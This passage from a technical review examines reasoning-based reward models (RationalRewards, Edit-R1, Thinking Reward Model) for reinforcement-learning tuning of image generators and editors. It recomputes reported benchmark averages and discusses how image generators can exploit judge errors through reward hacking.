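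In direct comparisons on single rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. For example, on GenEval, an automatic test of whether the right objects appear in the right arrangement, it raised the open generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. The starting score is low partly because Zheng and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling. With guidance on, the untuned generator scores 0.63.

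### What the image model learns from

Wang and colleagues compute the raw reward R as the plain average of the aspect scores that apply. Their released code then converts this average from a 1-to-4 scale to a 0-to-1 scale, before DiffusionNFT rescales it within the group.

The average doesn't show which aspect went wrong. In the earlier example, image A turned the car blue but lost a window of the house, and scored 3.9 for following the instruction, 2.4 for preservation and 3.5 for visual quality. Another edit that kept every window but left half the car red might score 2.4, 3.9 and 3.5. Both average 3.27, so both get the same weight in the loss, although they need opposite corrections. Image models can also exploit such averages, a danger that Zhao and colleagues examine in their work on FIRM.

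During reinforcement learning, the image model never receives the critique, which is hard to reconcile with how Wang and colleagues describe the method. They write in the paper that the rationales replace opaque scalar rewards in reinforcement learning with "explanations of what to improve and why", and on the project page that the separate aspects produce "denser learning signals" during this training. Both descriptions fit prompt rewriting better. In reinforcement learning, the image model can learn that windows matter only if edits that keep them score higher, on average, than edits that lose them.

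Scoring several aspects could still make that one number more accurate. If three scores had independent errors of the same size, their average would have an error about 42% smaller than each score's. The same judge's errors about the same image are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Writing reasons might also improve each score by directing the judge's attention to a flaw before it gives a number.

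### Setting up the comparison

Wang and colleagues trained with groups of 16 images at a resolution of 512 × 512. They took the prompts from EditReward's dataset and from HPDv3, which had also supplied preference pairs for training RationalRewards. To leave room for improvement, they kept only the prompts where RationalRewards gave the generator's first images an average score below 3.0. If the runs with other judges used the same prompts, this selection could favor RationalRewards, because the other judges may not have given those images low scores.

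Each run used 16 A100 GPUs, half for training and half for running the judge. According to the paper's main text, each image model took about 384 GPU-hours, or one full day on all 16 GPUs. The table of settings lists about 16 GPU-hours, which would be one hour.

The scalar reward was EditReward for editing and MultiReward for text-to-image generation. MultiReward came from Zheng and colleagues, whose version combines GenEval, three older automatic scores (PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1), and a check on whether text in the image is readable and correct. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they used all five or followed the same training schedule.

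### Text-to-image results and their averages

The printed overall score on UniGenBench++ is within 0.1 of the average of the ten category scores for the three untuned generators and eight other models in the same table, but not for most of the tuned versions. The following table gives the recomputed averages, with the printed overall scores in parentheses.

| Generator | Untuned | MultiReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
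|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 60.97 (60.97) | 60.08 (60.12) | 64.63 (66.53) | 67.94 (70.34) |
| SD-3.5-Medium | 60.68 (60.71) | 59.58 (62.55) | 62.71 (66.71) | 65.78 (70.56) |
| Qwen-Image | 78.35 (78.36) | 75.61 (75.61) | 79.57 (80.17) | 81.11 (82.60) |

RationalRewards still comes first on all three generators, followed by Qwen3-VL-32B, but its gains are smaller. FLUX.1-dev gains 7.0 points instead of 9.4, Qwen-Image gains 2.8 instead of 4.2, and SD-3.5-Medium (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium) gains 5.1 instead of 9.9. MultiReward's result on SD-3.5-Medium changes from a gain of 1.8 points in the printed scores to a loss of 1.1 in the category averages.

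The cause of the mismatch is unclear. Leaving out any single category doesn't reproduce the printed totals for FLUX.1-dev and SD-3.5-Medium trained with RationalRewards. Weighting the categories should have affected the untuned models as well. The category scores themselves could also be wrong, which would make the recomputed averages wrong too.

Wang and colleagues make a second slip in the main text. They compare the 70.34 for FLUX.1-dev with 62.55 for MultiReward and 66.71 for Qwen3-VL-32B, but the last two figures belong to SD-3.5-Medium. They have posted no correction on the project page.

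The category scores show where the gains came from. These are six of the ten categories, before and after training with RationalRewards.

| Category | FLUX.1-dev | SD-3.5-Medium | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the image | 32.18 → 52.57 | 15.23 → 10.05 | 72.13 → 79.76 |
| Compound | 45.75 → 57.67 | 53.35 → 67.98 | 72.94 → 78.82 |
| Attributes | 67.20 → 76.36 | 66.99 → 81.49 | 87.93 → 87.82 |
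| Logical reasoning | 29.77 → 40.53 | 37.73 → 42.37 | 51.59 → 52.88 |
| Grammar | 62.30 → 60.29 | 59.89 → 58.68 | 60.96 → 66.21 |
| Style | 85.00 → 87.20 | 89.80 → 89.60 | 94.70 → 96.60 |

Text rendering accounts for almost 30% of the improvement in FLUX.1-dev. In SD-3.5-Medium, however, training with the same reward lowered the text rendering score by a third, from 15.23 to 10.05. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this drop. RationalRewards scores text separately, but includes that score in the average only when a prompt asks for text. If few training prompts did, the generator could lose some of its ability to render text without lowering its reward much. It may also have rendered text so badly from the start that the images in a group rarely differed enough to show how to improve it.

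MultiReward instead raised SD-3.5-Medium's text rendering score to 21.84, which makes sense if the reward included the text check. Its main weakness was style, where all three generators lost 9 to 12 points. On FLUX.1-dev and SD-3.5-Medium, that loss accounts for the whole drop in the average.

Zheng and colleagues had much better results with MultiReward on the same SD-3.5-Medium. Compared with the untuned generator using guidance, GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.91. Scores from three judges not used in training, including ImageReward, also rose. Zheng's team trained in five stages, switching between sets of prompts, so some of the difference may come from how carefully each team trained with this reward. UniGenBench++ also measures different abilities from those three judges.

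### Editing results

For editing, Wang and colleagues report these overall scores.

| Editor and benchmark | Untuned | EditReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], ImgEdit-Bench | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.84 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], GEdit-Bench | 6.51 | 6.88 | 6.82 | 7.37 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, ImgEdit-Bench | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.38 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, GEdit-Bench | 7.56 | 7.77 | 7.79 | 8.29 |

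RationalRewards leads by about half a point on GEdit-Bench and by 0.13 to 0.17 on ImgEdit-Bench. The printed ImgEdit-Bench totals differ from a plain average of the nine categories by up to 0.07. An untuned editor shows a gap of that size too, so the gap doesn't set the tuned models apart as it does on UniGenBench++.

The gains on ImgEdit-Bench are uneven. About two thirds of Qwen-Image-Edit's improvement comes from one category, extracting an object from an image, where its score rose from 3.43 to 4.09. Its scores fell from 4.38 to 4.25 for changing backgrounds and from 4.69 to 4.52 for changing actions. FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]'s score for removing objects barely changed with training, going from 2.94 to 2.92, although this was one of the editor's weakest skills and had plenty of room to improve.

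Wang and colleagues also tested both editors on PICA-Bench, which measures how physically realistic edits are. Training with RationalRewards raised FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]'s score from 41.07 to 44.25 and Qwen-Image-Edit's from 49.71 to 54.11. Versions fine-tuned on examples of physically realistic edits scored lower, at 41.93 and 52.06.

For FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], the totals again mix two ways of averaging. The 44.25 after reinforcement learning is the plain average of the eight aspects. Averaged the same way, the untuned editor scores 41.95 and the version fine-tuned on physics examples scores 43.00. This reduces the gain over the untuned editor from 3.2 points to 2.3, and the lead over the fine-tuned version from 2.3 points to 1.3. Reflections improved most, from 43.84 to 54.81, while refraction, the effects of light sources and local changes of state all got worse. The PICA-Bench tests show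 that the training carried over at least partly to physical realism, but they don't show that a reasoning judge was needed, because they include no version trained with another judge.

### What the comparisons isolate

The ability to explain scores did not by itself make a judge a better reward. Two of the judges, RationalRewards and Qwen3-VL-32B, write their reasons, but they performed very differently. Qwen3-VL-32B is four times the size of RationalRewards, yet in editing it did no better than EditReward, which outputs only a number. Its results were within 0.06 points of EditReward's on every row of the editing table.

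Accuracy in choosing between two images does not explain the gap in training results between RationalRewards and Qwen3-VL-32B either. On human preference tests, RationalRewards leads Qwen3-VL-32B, its former teacher, by at most 3.8 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to stability. They argue that a general-purpose VLM gives noticeably different scores to images of similar quality and that this noise disturbs training, whereas RationalRewards learned consistent scores from human preferences. This is plausible, because DiffusionNFT learns entirely from differences within a group. But they do not report the obvious test of having both models score the same images several times and comparing how much the scores vary.

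Besides the explanations, RationalRewards and EditReward differ in the amount of data they learned from and in accuracy. RationalRewards is more accurate, and its better scores could explain the half-point lead on GEdit-Bench whether or not they came from writing reasons. The text-to-image comparison is even less controlled, since MultiReward combines older measures and was never trained on the preference pairs that RationalRewards learned from. As in the accuracy tests, there is no control model trained on the same human choices without the rationales. The researchers also report one score per setting, with no repeated runs, so the normal variation between runs is unknown.

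### Does having to explain prevent reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues make a further claim for reasoning reward models, which is that they resist reward hacking. A scalar model, they argue, compresses everything into one number, and a generator can raise that number by exploiting the model's biases. A judge that has to give coherent reasons before scoring would find it harder to justify a high score for a bad image. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

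1. The judge writes its reasons before its scores.
2. The scores follow from those reasons.
3. The reasons describe what is really in the image.
4. A generator can therefore raise its reward only by making better images.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether the reward model wrote each score before or after its justification in the reinforcement learning runs. In the paper's prompts for judging single images, each aspect's score comes before its justification, but the prompts released with the code reverse this order. The order matters because a language model generates text from beginning to end, so a justification that comes after a score can't affect that score, although it may still influence the scores for later aspects.

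A judge that writes its reasons before its score doesn't necessarily base the score on them. It still has access to the image when it writes the score and can respond to features it never mentioned. *RightDiff* (2026) shows that a judge can reach good verdicts without giving good reasons. The paper trained two judges to compare responses, rewarding one only for picking the right winner and the other also for identifying the right differences. Over 200 training steps, both earned about the same reward for their verdicts, but the first judge's explanations matched the real differences less and less. RationalRewards learned by imitating filtered rationales rather than through this kind of training, so its explanations may not have drifted in the same way.

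The link between the reasons and the image is the weakest part of the argument. The filter in RationalRewards' training checked whether a rationale supported the human choice, but not whether it was true, and nothing checks the rationales during reinforcement learning. A generator can therefore exploit errors in the judge's descriptions, just as it can exploit errors in a bare score. For example, an editing model could learn to blur the front of the house slightly, so that the judge fails to detect a missing window and describes the house as intact. The judge would then give a high score with a coherent justification, and DiffusionNFT would reinforce the blur.

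Some of the argument doesn't depend on the reasons being true. Having a judge score instruction following, preservation and visual quality in turn may stop it from relying on one shortcut, such as favoring vivid colors. An image would then have to fool the judge on several aspects to get full marks, though fooling it on just one would still raise the average. A model that gave several scores without any text might offer the same protection.

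Wang and colleagues support the claim with training curves and sample images. When they trained Qwen-Image with MultiReward, the reward kept rising while the images became visibly worse. The overall benchmark score also fell, from 78.35 to 75.61, and the style score fell from 94.70 to 83.75. This is good evidence of reward hacking in that run.

When Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] were trained with RationalRewards as the judge, their reward on held-out prompts rose together with their benchmark scores. Because the benchmarks use other models as graders, this is evidence against severe reward hacking in those two runs. It is weaker evidence about flaws that RationalRewards and the graders all tend to miss, and there are no human ratings of the trained models' images.

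The curves do not show that explanation made the difference. Wang and colleagues attribute MultiReward's trouble to its inability to distinguish between a strong generator's images, which is a problem of accuracy. EditReward also gives only a number, and its reward curve was unstable, but it didn't cause a comparable decline. Both editors improved on GEdit-Bench after training with it, and the only drop in overall score was 0.02 points, for Qwen-Image-Edit on ImgEdit-Bench.

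With RationalRewards, the spread of rewards narrowed during training. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of smooth convergence. They may be right, since a reliably good generator produces images of similar quality. But the spread would also narrow if the generator had settled on a kind of image in which the judge could no longer detect differences. They do not state how many rounds they trained for, so it is unclear how heavily they optimized against the judge or whether reward hacking would have appeared later. They also show no curve for SD-3.5-Medium, the generator whose text-rendering score fell by a third.

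## Edit-R1: checking an edit against a list of principles

RationalRewards scores every edit on the same few broad aspects. Edit-R1, which Guo and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong published in April 2026, gives its judge a list of yes-or-no questions written for the particular edit. For "make the red car blue", one question might be whether the house still has all its windows. (The 2025 framework behind UniWorld-V2 shares the name Edit-R1 but is a different system.)

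Guo and colleagues also tuned one editor with five judges of different accuracy. At the lower end of the range, a more accurate judge produced a better editor, but near the top, a large gain in accuracy made almost no difference to the editor's quality.

### Ten questions about one edit

Seed-1.5-VL, a VLM from ByteDance, first turns the source image and the instruction into about ten questions, called principles. It is prompted to write three or four questions on whether the edit follows the instruction, three or four on what the edit should keep, and two or three on general image quality. The prompt also includes four sample lists, drawn at random from 60 that experts wrote. The judge is therefore given its criteria, whereas the Thinking Reward Model writes its own. All edits of the same image are scored on the same questions, which helps make their scores comparable.

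In the researchers' example, the source image shows a modern garage with a white sports car and a black one, and the instruction is "Change the style to Chinese style". The table lists the questions, shortened, with the judge's answers for one edit.

| Question | Category | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the garage changed from modern to Chinese style? | Follow | 1 |
| Are there two sports cars, one white and one black? | Follow | 1 |
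| Are the two cars parked in a Chinese-style garage? | Follow | 1 |
| Do the walls, roof and partitions look Chinese? | Keep | 1 |
| Do the garage's colors suit the Chinese style? | Keep | 1 |
| Is the white car the same as in the source? | Keep | 0 |
| Is the black car the same as in the source? | Keep | 0 |
| Is the image free of structural collapse? | Quality | 1 |
| Is the image clear? | Quality | 1 |
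| Do the cars and the Chinese elements fit together? | Quality | 1 |

The average is 0.8, and the judge gives a final score of 7 out of 10. Its reasoning suggests that the white car was a convertible and now has a hard top, but treats the changed cars as less important because the instruction was about style.

Two of the four "keep" questions actually test the requested change. The other two test preservation, and the edit fails both. A user who wanted to see those particular cars in a Chinese garage might score the edit much lower than 7.

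Guo and colleagues describe the final score as a weighted combination of the answers but give no weights. They instruct the judge not to rely on the average alone but to consider how hard the remaining faults would be to fix, with 5 meaning partly usable and 8 nearly usable. The questions direct the judge's attention to specific details, but the judge must still decide how to turn the ten answers into one score.

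Under one rule in the prompt, an edit that returns the source unchanged scores 0, so editors can't earn a high reward that way. Other rules conflict. For example, white borders result in a score of 0 in one part of the prompt and a minor deduction in another.

### Selecting the reasoning to imitate

The first training stage started with 200,000 pairs of images and instructions from a public dataset. The researchers chose half at random, and GPT-4o selected the other half for difficulty, favoring instructions with several changes, fine details, implied meanings or exact positions. Editing models including FLUX.1 Kontext, Bagel and ByteDance's SeedEdit 3.0 then carried out the instructions, producing about 2 million cases, roughly ten per instruction. Each case included the edited image, its source image and a list of questions.

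For every case, VLMs such as Seed-1.5-VL and Seed-1.6-VL wrote several assessments, using different prompts and settings. Seed-1.5-VL then acted as an inspector, giving its own answer to each question based on the images and all the candidate assessments. The assessment that agreed with the inspector most often went into the training set. For example, if two assessments of the garage differed only on the white car, and the inspector answered 0, the assessment with the 0 would go into the training set. Two versions of the open VLM Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, learned to reproduce the selected assessments through supervised fine-tuning.

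The filter in RationalRewards used the human choice but not the images. The Edit-R1 inspector has no human choice to work from, but it does use the images, so it can reject an assessment that misreports a detail, as long as one of the questions covers that detail and the inspector doesn't make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are likely because the inspector also generated some of the candidates and is given all of them before it answers, although its prompt forbids copying. Its reference answers cover only the individual questions, so this step doesn't check the final score.

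### GCPO: learning from pairs while scoring single images

After the first stage, the judge still made errors, such as accepting an edit for "move to the left" when the object had barely moved. Guo and colleagues therefore collected about 10,000 pairs of edits in which people had chosen the better one, leaving out pairs rated as equal. Because the judge scores one image at a time, they devised Group Contrastive Preference Optimization (GCPO) to train it on these comparisons.

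The judge assesses each image of a pair N times, with different reasoning each time. Call its scores for the preferred image w₁ to w_N and its scores for the rejected image l₁ to l_N. Each assessment then earns a reward between 0 and 1:

win ratio of wⱼ = (number of l scores below wⱼ) / N

loss ratio of lⱼ = (number of w scores above lⱼ) / N

The advantage of an assessment is its ratio minus the mean ratio for the same image. Suppose the judge gives the preferred image scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the rejected image scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1.

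| Image | Score | Ratio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 4 | 1.00 | 0.3125 |
| Preferred | 3 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Preferred | 3 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Preferred | 2 | 0.25 | −0.4375 |
| Rejected | 3 | 0.25 | −0.4375 |
| Rejected | 2 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Rejected | 2 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Rejected | 1 | 1.00 | 0.3125 |

A score of 3 for the preferred image beats only three of the rejected image's four scores, because a tie does not count as a win. The mean ratio is 0.6875 for both images. Training makes the words of assessments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The largest corrections apply to the assessment that gave the preferred image only 2 and the one that gave the rejected image 3.

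The paper's text at one point reverses the definition of the loss ratio, making it the share of preferred scores that are lower. That version would reward the judge for overrating the worse image. This report uses the definition given in both the formula and a figure caption.

GCPO stops widening the gap between the two images' scores once every score for the preferred image is above every score for the rejected one, because all the ratios are then 1 and all the advantages are 0. The Bradley-Terry loss would keep widening the gap. GCPO also provides no training signal for a pair that the judge always gets wrong, since all the ratios and advantages are then 0. It can therefore correct only mistakes that the judge sometimes avoids. It rewards an assessment only for its score, so a false reason that leads to the right order also becomes more likely.

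One example from Guo and colleagues suggests that GCPO can still make individual answers more accurate. The instruction was to turn a person's top red and leave everything else unchanged, including a light blue hat. The rejected edit also turned the hat red. Before GCPO, the judge answered 1 to all ten questions for both edits. After GCPO, it gave the rejected edit a 0 for the hat and kept its other answers the same. The accompanying commentary wrongly describes the judge's earlier 1 for the red hat as a correct detection of the error.

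### What "verify" means in the ablation

Guo and colleagues tested the judges on human choices between edits of 5,000 further images, again without ties. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Thinking only | Verification only | Both | Both, then GCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-R1, 3B | 64.1 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| Edit-R1, 7B | 68.9 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 82.2 |
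| Seed-1.6-VL | 71.2 | 69.4 | 77.2 | – |
| Seed-1.5-VL | 72.2 | – | 79.3 | – |

"Thinking" means writing out reasoning before giving the score. The paper uses "verification" for both the judge's check of an edit against the principles and the inspector's selection of training data. For the trained judges, the table doesn't make clear which of the two the researchers removed.

The Seed models help distinguish the possible meanings of "verification". The researchers used these models without further training, so here it can only mean checking the principles. Adding this check to thinking raised the models' accuracy by 6.0 and 7.1 points, about as much as the 5.2 and 6.5 points for the trained judges. Checking the principles may therefore account for most of the trained judges' gain. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy fell significantly without the data selection, but they give no separate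 figure.

GCPO added another 6.8 points at 7B. The student became more accurate than Seed-1.5-VL, which had supplied its questions and reference answers, only after training on human choices. Guo and colleagues credit human preferences rather than the amount of data, because the 10,000 pairs equal less than 1% of the first stage's data. This is plausible, but they did not train a judge on the same pairs with another method, so it is unclear how much GCPO itself contributed.

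The test images come from the same dataset as the training images, and from some of the same editors. GCPO raised the 7B judge's accuracy from 73.3% to 78.2% on EditScore's version of EditReward-Bench, which another team built. EditScore-7B scores 65.9% there, or 72.7% when it averages four assessments of each image. Guo and colleagues class EditScore as a judge that doesn't reason, but *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes its reasoning before its scores. Edit-R1's lead over EditScore therefore doesn't measure what reasoning adds.

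### Flow-GRPO and the missing gradient

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two broad ways to tune a flow model for a reward. One differentiates through the whole sampling process, and the other estimates from probabilities which outputs to make more likely. ReFL, an earlier method for image models, needs the reward's derivative, which a judge that writes text can't supply.

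Suppose the judge answers 1 to the question about the white car. A tiny change to one pixel slightly alters the probabilities of the possible answers, but the judge still writes 1 and the score stays the same. A larger change may flip the answer to 0 and make the score jump. If the randomness in the judge's wording is held fixed, the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives no direction for improving the image.

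Flow-GRPO works with probabilities instead, but ordinary flow sampling has none to offer, because the starting noise determines every later step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore made each step random. A step of size h from time t becomes

xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h·[v + (σₜ² / 2t)·n] + σₜ·√h·z

Here v is the predicted velocity, z is fresh random noise, and σₜ sets the amount of randomness. The term n = xₜ + (1 − t)·v is the model's estimate of the noise in the mixture. If σₜ is 0, this is the ordinary step. Otherwise, it removes a little more of the estimated noise and adds fresh noise in its place. Liu and colleagues chose the proportions so that, in theory, the mixtures at each time follow the same distribution as with the ordinary step. The sampler can then try different paths without changing the overall range of images.

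Each step is now a draw from a bell curve with a known center and width, so its probability is easy to compute. Let ρ be the probability of a step under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model that generated the image. Flow-GRPO maximizes the average, over all images and steps, of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·A) − β·KL

A is the finished image's group-relative advantage, which all its steps share, and δ limits how much the model gains from a single update.

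As an example with a single number, suppose the old model's step had its center at 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the sample landed at 1.2. If training moves the center to 1.1, ρ rises to 1.45. Image D in the earlier group had an advantage of 0.82. With a δ of 0.2, the first term stops growing at 1.2 × 0.82 = 0.98, so moving the center as far as 1.1 in one update doesn't increase it further. Image C had an advantage of −1.63, so training would move the center away from the sampled value.

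The KL term, with weight β, penalizes the tuned model for moving away from the original. When Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for the GenEval test, it scored 0.95 with or without the penalty, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. When they used a human-preference reward, leaving out the penalty made the model produce nearly identical images from different starting noise. Guo and colleagues keep the penalty and set β to 0.04.

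Liu and colleagues also found that training works with rough images. They used 10 sampling steps per image during training and the usual 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

### Judge accuracy and editor gains

Guo and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to tune FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] with five judges. The table gives each judge's accuracy (in percent) on the researchers' own test and the editor's scores on GEdit-Bench.

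| Judge | Accuracy | Consistency | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned editor) | – | 6.27 | 7.25 | 5.77 |
| 3B, first stage only | 69.3 | 6.52 | 6.26 | 5.63 |
| 3B with GCPO | 72.0 | 6.67 | 7.09 | 6.10 |
| 7B, first stage only | 75.4 | 6.81 | 7.25 | 6.20 |
| Seed-1.5-VL | 79.3 | 6.74 | 6.44 | 6.03 |
| 7B with GCPO | 82.2 | 6.86 | 7.20 | 6.24 |

GCPO added 2.7 points of accuracy to the 3B judge and raised the editor's overall score from 5.63, which is worse than the untuned editor's, to 6.10. It added 6.8 points to the 7B judge but raised the editor's score only from 6.20 to 6.24, a difference that could easily be chance with one reported result per judge. Seed-1.5-VL is more accurate than the first-stage 7B judge, but the editor trained with it scores 0.17 lower.

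The quality scores explain much of this. All five judges improved the editor's consistency score, by 0.25 to 0.59, but none improved its image quality. The first-stage 3B judge and Seed-1.5-VL lowered quality by 0.99 and 0.81, respectively. The editors trained with those two judges seem to have learned to carry out more of each instruction while introducing visible flaws. This looks like reward hacking, where the judge rewards the change without penalizing the damage. Accuracy on pairs would not reveal such a weakness, because it counts every error equally.

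It also combines skills, and judges are better at some of these than others. In tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 67.3% of pairs when judging instruction following, but only 60.2% when judging preservation of the rest of the image. Preservation is still hard for newer and larger models. In *PreserveReward*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an average of 60.0% on preservation for a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. They train a specialized judge to spot small changes in the full images, with help from teachers that are given enlarged, matching crops of both images. The people who labeled pairs for Edit-R1 judged mainly on instruction following and overall quality, so GCPO may improve preservation less.

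The link may also be weak because accuracy tests and reinforcement learning involve different comparisons. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) points out that existing tests mostly compare the outputs of different editors, while reinforcement learning compares several attempts by one editor. A judge could do well on a test by recognizing the typical look of the stronger editor, but this would not help it rank a group of attempts by FLUX.1 Kontext. The benchmark therefore includes pairs from a single editor, sampled with the kind of randomness that Flow-GRPO adds. In its overall results, general-purpose VLMs did better than open reward models, even those trained on human preferences.

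Luo and colleagues ran a similar comparison with OmniGen2, an open model that scored 6.28 on GEdit-Bench before tuning. They measured accuracy on their own EditReward-Bench.

| Judge | Accuracy | Editor's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2 | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 6.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5 | 6.73 |
| EditScore-7B, average of four assessments | 72.7 | 6.68 |

The least accurate judge again produced no gain, and the two most accurate produced nearly equal gains. The top two scores may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4.1 also grades GEdit-Bench, and EditScore was trained on GPT-4.1's scores.

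Luo and colleagues also trained two versions of EditScore-7B, one on scores from GPT-4.1 and one on scores from GPT-5. The two were almost equally accurate, at 63.7% and 63.8%, but the first version's scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.87 compared with 2.53 for the second. The editor trained with the first version did slightly better, scoring 6.38 against 6.29 when GPT-4.1 was the grader and 5.83 against 5.77 when GPT-5 was. The researchers conclude that the spread of a judge's scores can matter more than the accuracy of the model that labeled its training data.

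These differences are small, and the raw spread can't be the whole explanation, because stretching all the scores equally would leave the group-relative advantages unchanged. A wider spread helps only if it increases the gap between good and bad attempts relative to the random variation in the judge's scores. Averaging four assessments reduces that variation, and Luo and colleagues found that averaging made the editor learn faster and reach a higher score.

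They also tuned FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] with Flow-GRPO, using EditScore as the reward, and its overall score rose from 6.15 to 6.87. This 0.72 gain is larger than Edit-R1's 0.47, although Edit-R1 is the more accurate judge on EditScore's own benchmark. The two setups differ too much to rank the judges as rewards, but the results don't support choosing a reward by accuracy alone.

The choice of judge also affects which skills improve. At 7B, GCPO raised the editor's consistency score for changing a subject's motion from 3.85 to 4.42 and for retouching portraits from 3.68 to 4.22, but lowered it for changing materials from 7.10 to 6.82. *RewardHarness* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between two judges in the same Flow-GRPO setup. EditReward helped more with adding and replacing objects, while the paper's own judge helped more with adjusting and extracting objects and changing backgrounds.

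### A stronger editor and a human comparison

Guo and colleagues also tuned Qwen-Image-Edit with their best judge, but its overall score rose only from 7.45 to 7.50. Motion changes improved from 4.01 to 4.62, while text editing fell from 9.00 to 8.69. They suggest that the editor had little left to gain because it already benefited from selecting the best of several outputs. For this they cite Luo and colleagues, who instead mention the editor's earlier post-training. But the same editor rose from 7.56 to 8.29 in the RationalRewards results, which suggests that it did have room to improve, unless much of that gain came from differences in setup.

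Human annotators also compared edits from the original FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] with those from the version tuned by the 7B judge with GCPO, rating the tuned version's result as better, comparable or worse. The share of better ratings exceeded the share of worse ratings by 23.2 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the gain does not come only from how GPT-4.1 grades edits. Guo and colleagues do not say how many people took part or how many pairs they rated, so the margin of error is unknown. The annotators also saw no results from editors tuned with the other judges, so the study does not show whether people would notice any benefit from GCPO's extra 6.8 points of accuracy.

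## Thinking Reward Model: writing the criteria before scoring

The Thinking Reward Model (TRM), which Bai and colleagues published in October 2026, writes its own questions with access to the finished image. Edit-R1 instead receives its questions from another model, which writes them without access to the edited image. TRM judges both text-to-image outputs and edited images, one at a time.

Tuning with TRM improved all three generators and all five editors in the paper's tests. But Bai and colleagues did not train a version without the questions, so their results cannot show how much writing the criteria contributes.

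### One edit, from checklist to score

TRM's output has four parts: a checklist of yes-or-no questions, an answer of 1 or 0 to each, a summary for each of three dimensions, and a score from 0 to 10. For edits, the dimensions are instruction following, visual consistency and visual quality. For text-to-image generation, aesthetics replaces visual consistency.

In image A from the earlier example, the red car became blue, but the house lost a window. TRM might write this checklist for that image.

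| Question | Dimension | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the body of the car blue? | Instruction following | 1 |
| Is the body free of leftover red? | Instruction following | 1 |
| Does the car have the same shape and wheels as before? | Visual consistency | 1 |
| Does the house have all its windows? | Visual consistency | 0 |
| Do the reflections on the paint look natural? | Visual quality | 1 |
| Is the image free of blur and artifacts? | Visual quality | 1 |

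It would then note under visual consistency that a window is missing, and might give a score of 6.5. Five of the six answers are 1, but as in Edit-R1, the score doesn't have to equal that share. An edit that is almost identical to the source scores 0. The prompt also tells the judge to consider important problems that the checklist missed.

RationalRewards would score the same edit on its fixed dimensions, and the missing window would fall under image faithfulness. Its scoring guide doesn't mention windows, so the judge has to detect the loss while writing its justification. TRM has to detect it earlier, while writing the checklist. If the checklist leaves out the window, TRM may never check for it.

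Because TRM writes a checklist for each image, it can check for flaws that only one attempt has, such as a sixth finger. But two edits of the same photo may then be scored on different criteria, and part of the gap between their scores may come from one checklist being stricter. Kan and colleagues kept the rubric fixed during RubricRM's reinforcement learning for a similar reason. They also found that rubrics RubricRM generated repeatedly for the same editing instruction had an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.61 for rubrics from different types of instruction. Bai and colleagues do not report how much TRM's checklists vary.

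### Data and training formats

The first training stage uses about 20,000 generation cases and 28,000 editing cases. Some of the editing cases come from EditScore's data. Bai and colleagues reduced the share of very good and very bad edits in that data, so the judge trains on a larger share of mediocre ones. For other cases, they took source images and instructions from existing benchmarks and collected results from editing models of different strengths.

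A teacher model wrote the checklists, and experts reviewed them for gaps, repetition and questions that no one could answer from the image. The teacher then answered the questions and gave scores, which the experts calibrated. For text-to-image generation, a single teacher's scores barely distinguished images of similar quality, so the researchers added scores from other models. They don't say how many experts took part or how many labels the experts changed.

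Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B, an open VLM, mixes three formats.

| Format | Given with the case | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric generation | Nothing more | The checklist |
| Rubric-based scoring | A finished checklist | Answers, summaries and score |
| Integrated evaluation | Nothing more | The whole assessment |

TRM works in the third format after training, and the other two let it practice each half separately.

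This stage treats each image separately, so it gives the model little practice in ranking two good edits. For the second stage, Bai and colleagues assembled about 4,000 pairs, using the gap between the first-stage model's scores to balance easy and hard comparisons. The generation pairs come from preference datasets. The editing pairs combine images from the first stage, and the paper describes no new human vote on them, so the "better" edit may just be the one with the higher score in the existing labels.

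### Why a Bradley-Terry reward drives scores apart

The researchers first tried a reward based on the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge assesses both images of a pair several times. An assessment that gives the preferred image the score s⁺ earns the average, over all scores s⁻ for the rejected image, of

σ((s⁺ − s⁻ − m) / τ)

Here m is a margin and τ sets how steeply the reward rises. As with the Bradley-Terry loss, a wider gap always earns more.

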